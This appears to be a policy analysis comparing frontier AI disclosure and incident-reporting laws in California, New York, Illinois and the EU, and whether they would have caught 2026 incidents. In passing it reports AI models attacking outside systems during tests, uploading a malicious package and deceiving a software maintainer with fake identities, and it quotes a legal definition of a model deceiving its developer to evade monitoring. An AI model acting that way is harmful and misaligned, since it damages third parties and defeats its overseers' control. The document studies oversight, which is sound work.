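The large-model filing comes closest to giving evidence about safeguards, since officials can try them out with test accounts. These tests mostly cover forbidden content, so asking a chatbot politically sensitive questions will not show whether it would plant malicious code while working as an agent.

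### What the newer laws require

The table gives the main duties of the largest developers.

| Law | Published | Sent only to an authority | Deadline for serious incidents | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Safety framework; report on each new model | Summaries of risks from internal use | 15 days | None required |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same, plus a list of developers that have filed | The same, plus contact details | 72 hours | None required |
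| Illinois's SB 315, from 1 January 2027 | Safety framework; report on each new model | Summaries of risks from internal use | 72 hours | Yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| EU AI Act with its code of practice, enforceable since August 2026 | Summary of training data; summaries of safety documents where needed | Safety framework; detailed report on each model | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Outside evaluators in many cases; the Commission can test models |

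SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to AGORA's archived copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these large developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing "catastrophic risk". The term covers a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve expert-level help from the model with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

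Frontier developers must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model, and it can be part of a system card. The report must include seven basic facts, such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

Apart from the release date, the seven facts would probably be the same for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, which behaved very differently in AISI's exercises. The summaries could reveal such a difference, but developers don't have to report how hard their testers tried, and they could leave out bad behaviour they judged to fall short of catastrophic risk.

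SB 53 is more original on internal use. Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. It may choose another "reasonable schedule" if it tells the office in writing. The law gives little guidance on what would make a summary useful. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) fill this gap in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* with a list covering the models' capabilities, how staff use them, the safeguards and who makes the decisions. They designed the list for private reports under these laws as well as for public system cards, because publishing some of the details would be risky.

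New York's RAISE Act requires the same framework and transparency reports as California, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. But in New York, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports, and a developer that wants a different schedule for its internal-use summaries needs the office's agreement. The New York State Senate's bill text also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement.

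That statement resembles a register entry for the company rather than for its models. It lists the developer's names, addresses and main owners, along with three people who will answer officials' questions. None of the three has to be able to switch a model off. The office will publish a list of the developers that have filed, and it can fine a developer $1,000 a day for not filing, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026). A year of fines would total $365,000, or 0.07% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large.

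Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). Developers will send their internal-use summaries to the state's emergency management agency and report critical incidents to both the agency and the attorney general (Illinois Senate GOP summary, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

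The law firm Cooley (2026) sees Illinois's audits as a step from transparency to verification. They are an advance, because neither California nor New York requires an independent check of what a developer reports. But *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes a compliance audit, and the developer writes the framework it has to comply with. If the framework promised two days of testing for a certain danger, an auditor could confirm that the two days of testing took place without learning what a month of testing would have found.

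### Would these laws have caught the incidents of 2026?

The American laws define a critical safety incident narrowly. In California and New York, one of four things must have happened:

1. Someone gained access to a model's weights, changed them or took them, and this led to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk came true and caused harm.
3. A developer lost control of a model, and this led to death or injury.
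4. A model deceived its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

Mythos 5's attacks during cybersecurity exercises don't clearly fit any of these. Nobody reported that the malicious package it uploaded caused deaths, injuries or damage on the required scale. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 used fake identities to deceive a software maintainer, not Anthropic. A developer could probably have kept both events from the authorities in these states without breaking the law, even though they were the near misses that other testers most needed to hear about.

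SB 53 also excludes from "deployment" any release to a third party that is mainly for evaluating the model, so giving AISI access to a new model would not have triggered a transparency report.

The reporting deadlines matter less than they seem to, because neither starts when the incident occurs. California's 15 days start when an incident is discovered, and New York's 72 hours start when the developer concludes that one has occurred or has enough facts to believe so. Anthropic overlooked its January incident in its first search and disclosed it in September. Even if that incident had been serious enough to report, the months when nobody knew about it would not have counted toward either deadline.

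California's incident reporting system rewards developers for not looking for incidents. Suppose two developers each have ten reportable incidents in a year. One searches its records thoroughly and reports eight, while the other barely looks and reports one. The state's annual summary, due from January 2027, must be anonymous and aggregated, so the public would learn only that nine incidents were reported. Officials who see the individual reports might think the careful developer was more dangerous. They could correct for this if each report included how many records the developer had searched, but the form doesn't require that.

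Penalties also differ widely. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York's can seek up to $3 million for a repeat violation. The European Union's maximum is 3% of annual sales, so it grows with the company. For a company with $500 million in annual sales, that maximum is $15 million, while a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of sales.

### The European rules

The EU AI Act sets two levels of duty for general-purpose models. Every provider must prepare technical documentation and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act presumes systemic risk when training a model takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers must notify the Commission when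 a model reaches that level, and the Commission must publish a list of such models.

A voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025, makes these general duties specific. A developer that signs the safety chapter sends the AI Office its safety framework and a report on each model, giving the model's evaluation results and the reasons for considering its risks acceptable. The developer has two days to file an initial report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. The European rules cover incidents that the American definition leaves out, because a breach of an outside company's systems can count even if no one is hurt.

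The Commission can also check what it receives. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the AI Office starts by requesting information, and a company that withholds it or gives misleading answers risks a fine. If the answers are insufficient, or if the Act's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, the office can evaluate the model itself, bring in independent experts and demand access, including to source code. A regulation that took effect on 10 August 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, sets out how providers must grant that access.

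Before August, the Commission had to negotiate for access to models. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic was under pressure to do the same with Mythos. A Commission spokesman said that once the new powers began, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if needed.

Staffing may now be the tighter limit. Before the powers began, Pisonero Hernández reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies and had opened a channel for whistleblowers. California's Office of Emergency Services and New York's financial regulator will face some of the same technical questions without the Commission's power to test a model.

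### What developers have disclosed so far

Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 is an example of how a real disclosure fills the table. It goes beyond the seven basic facts in SB 53 by covering the model's behaviour in tests, but its reassuring comparison with Opus 4.8 was a poor guide to attacks on outsiders. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those that a developer makes in good faith and on reasonable grounds, so a sincere rating that turns out to be wrong is probably lawful.

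The best source for comparing companies is the yearly index by Stanford researchers and their colleagues. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for what they disclose about how they build their models, what the models are like and how people use them. The average was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The twelve companies other than IBM averaged about 35.

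The fall is partly due to changes in method. The 2025 edition added questions, including some about how companies acquire data and monitor use, and covered companies that earlier editions had not, such as xAI and DeepSeek. The fall therefore does not reliably show whether the same companies became more secretive.

Writing its own report may also help a company's score, because the company can answer each question directly. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, seven companies, including IBM, Google and OpenAI, submitted reports about their models, and the researchers wrote the reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI.

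The index scores disclosure, so a high score does not tell an overseer that a model is safe. IBM's Granite 3.3 was not among the most capable models, and companies can earn points for disclosing environmental impact, which would not help anyone decide whether to release a model. The breakdown in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* suggests that customers influence disclosure more than regulators do. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points on average as the others on questions about how they build their models. According to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, xAI and Midjourney disclosed nothing about their models' risks or any steps to reduce them.

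The index was finished before SB 53 took effect, and the models it scored, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, are now old, so it is mainly useful today as a baseline. If the new laws work, the next editions should show the weakest large developers catching up in what they disclose about risks and safeguards, even if they still disclose nothing about other topics.

Compulsory disclosures about training data give an early indication of how companies respond to a vague duty. A separate Californian law, AB 2013, has required summaries of this data since January 2026. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all published disclosures, but that these varied widely in detail. Google posted a brief statement covering all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube, while Anthropic tried to address every item in the law.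 The paper attributes the underlying problem to a "specification gap", which lets companies produce the required document without giving the public the information lawmakers intended.

The European version has had a similar start. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported in August 2026 that many developers had published only cursory summaries of their training data, or none. The Commission wrote to more than 30 companies about copyright compliance, including some that had not published the form.

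No one seems to have measured compliance with SB 53 as a whole, but outsiders can easily test one of its duties. A large developer that makes a material change to its safety framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so anyone who saves copies can compare them. *Silent Revision* (2026) measures undisclosed changes in developers' frameworks. A researcher who finds a deleted sentence still has to argue that the change was material. Outsiders can't check the confidential summaries on internal use this way, because California exempts them from its public records law.

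### What the Commission still had to ask

The summer's incidents tested the European system almost as soon as the Commission's powers began. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own. Officials quoted by Euronext said that both companies had told the Commission before disclosing the incidents publicly. In September, Google reported that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

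The Commission therefore already knew that something had gone wrong, but it lacked detail. In late August it sent its first formal requests to some developers of the most advanced models. Euractiv reports that the Commission wanted to know how the developers protected models from theft by people or AI, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitored use after release. These questions match the table's rows on safeguards, testing and behaviour in real use.

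*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had also handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. One question was whether developers run their models in environments the models can't break out of. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October the Commission also wanted more information on the breaches themselves, including whether any of the affected organisations were in the EU.

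A regulator entitled to detailed model reports might have asked such basic questions for several reasons. The reports may have lacked detail. They may have described models on the market, while the incidents happened in testing. Or the Commission may have been using its new power as a routine first step, which would fit its decision not to write to developers it had already been in close contact with. The reports are confidential, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

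The second possibility exposes a gap in the AI Act, which exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers the incidents because they happened during tests. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption doesn't extend to testing "in real-world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory. This weakens the argument that a test qualifies because it reaches strangers' computers.

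On 6 December, more than four months after the first disclosures, the European Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission had also called a special meeting of its scientific panel in October on incidents in which developers lost control of models. A warning from the panel is one of the two routes to a compulsory evaluation.

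This was far quicker than the credit dispute in Vienna, but too slow to protect anyone during an incident. AISI's staff needed hours rather than months. A regulator working at the Commission's pace can punish a failure or require a change before the next model, but it must rely on developers and testers to stop an attack in progress.

### Do weak filings lead to stronger ones?

Supporters of disclosure laws accept that the first version will be incomplete. The think tank Brookings says California's approach starts with structured transparency and builds evidence for later rules, without freezing a valuable technology. Later events give this view some support. China began with a short form in 2022 and within about two years was testing chatbots before launch. Illinois adopted most of California's scheme about nine months after California enacted it, and added audits. New York's disclosure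 statement is thin, but it must contain "all the information required by the office", so officials may be able to require a list of models without a new law.

Critics think these laws could make people feel safer than they are. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) measures the law against ten principles and finds only partial or vague alignment. That result depends on the principles chosen, but the law's text makes the first objection hard to dispute.

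Direct evidence that explanations falsely reassure overseers is harder to find. The experiments with empty explanations did not involve officials at an oversight body. The nearest case among professionals is AISI's decision to connect Mythos 5 to the internet after Anthropic's reassuring system card, but AISI had also connected earlier models.

Weak rules also don't automatically become strong ones. Britain's compulsory register still has no reviews or penalties, and the Dutch register grew, but inspectors did not come to rely on it. China's stricter procedure reflected what the state wanted to know, and an overseer worried about dangerous abilities may want to add different requirements.

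The two sides disagree more about what should happen next than about SB 53 itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation calls the law a first step but objects to making it the national standard. If Congress copied SB 53 and barred states from going further, Illinois could lose its audits before the first one took place. The same text would do much less harm as a minimum that other legislatures could add to, because auditors could then check the written promises in the published frameworks.
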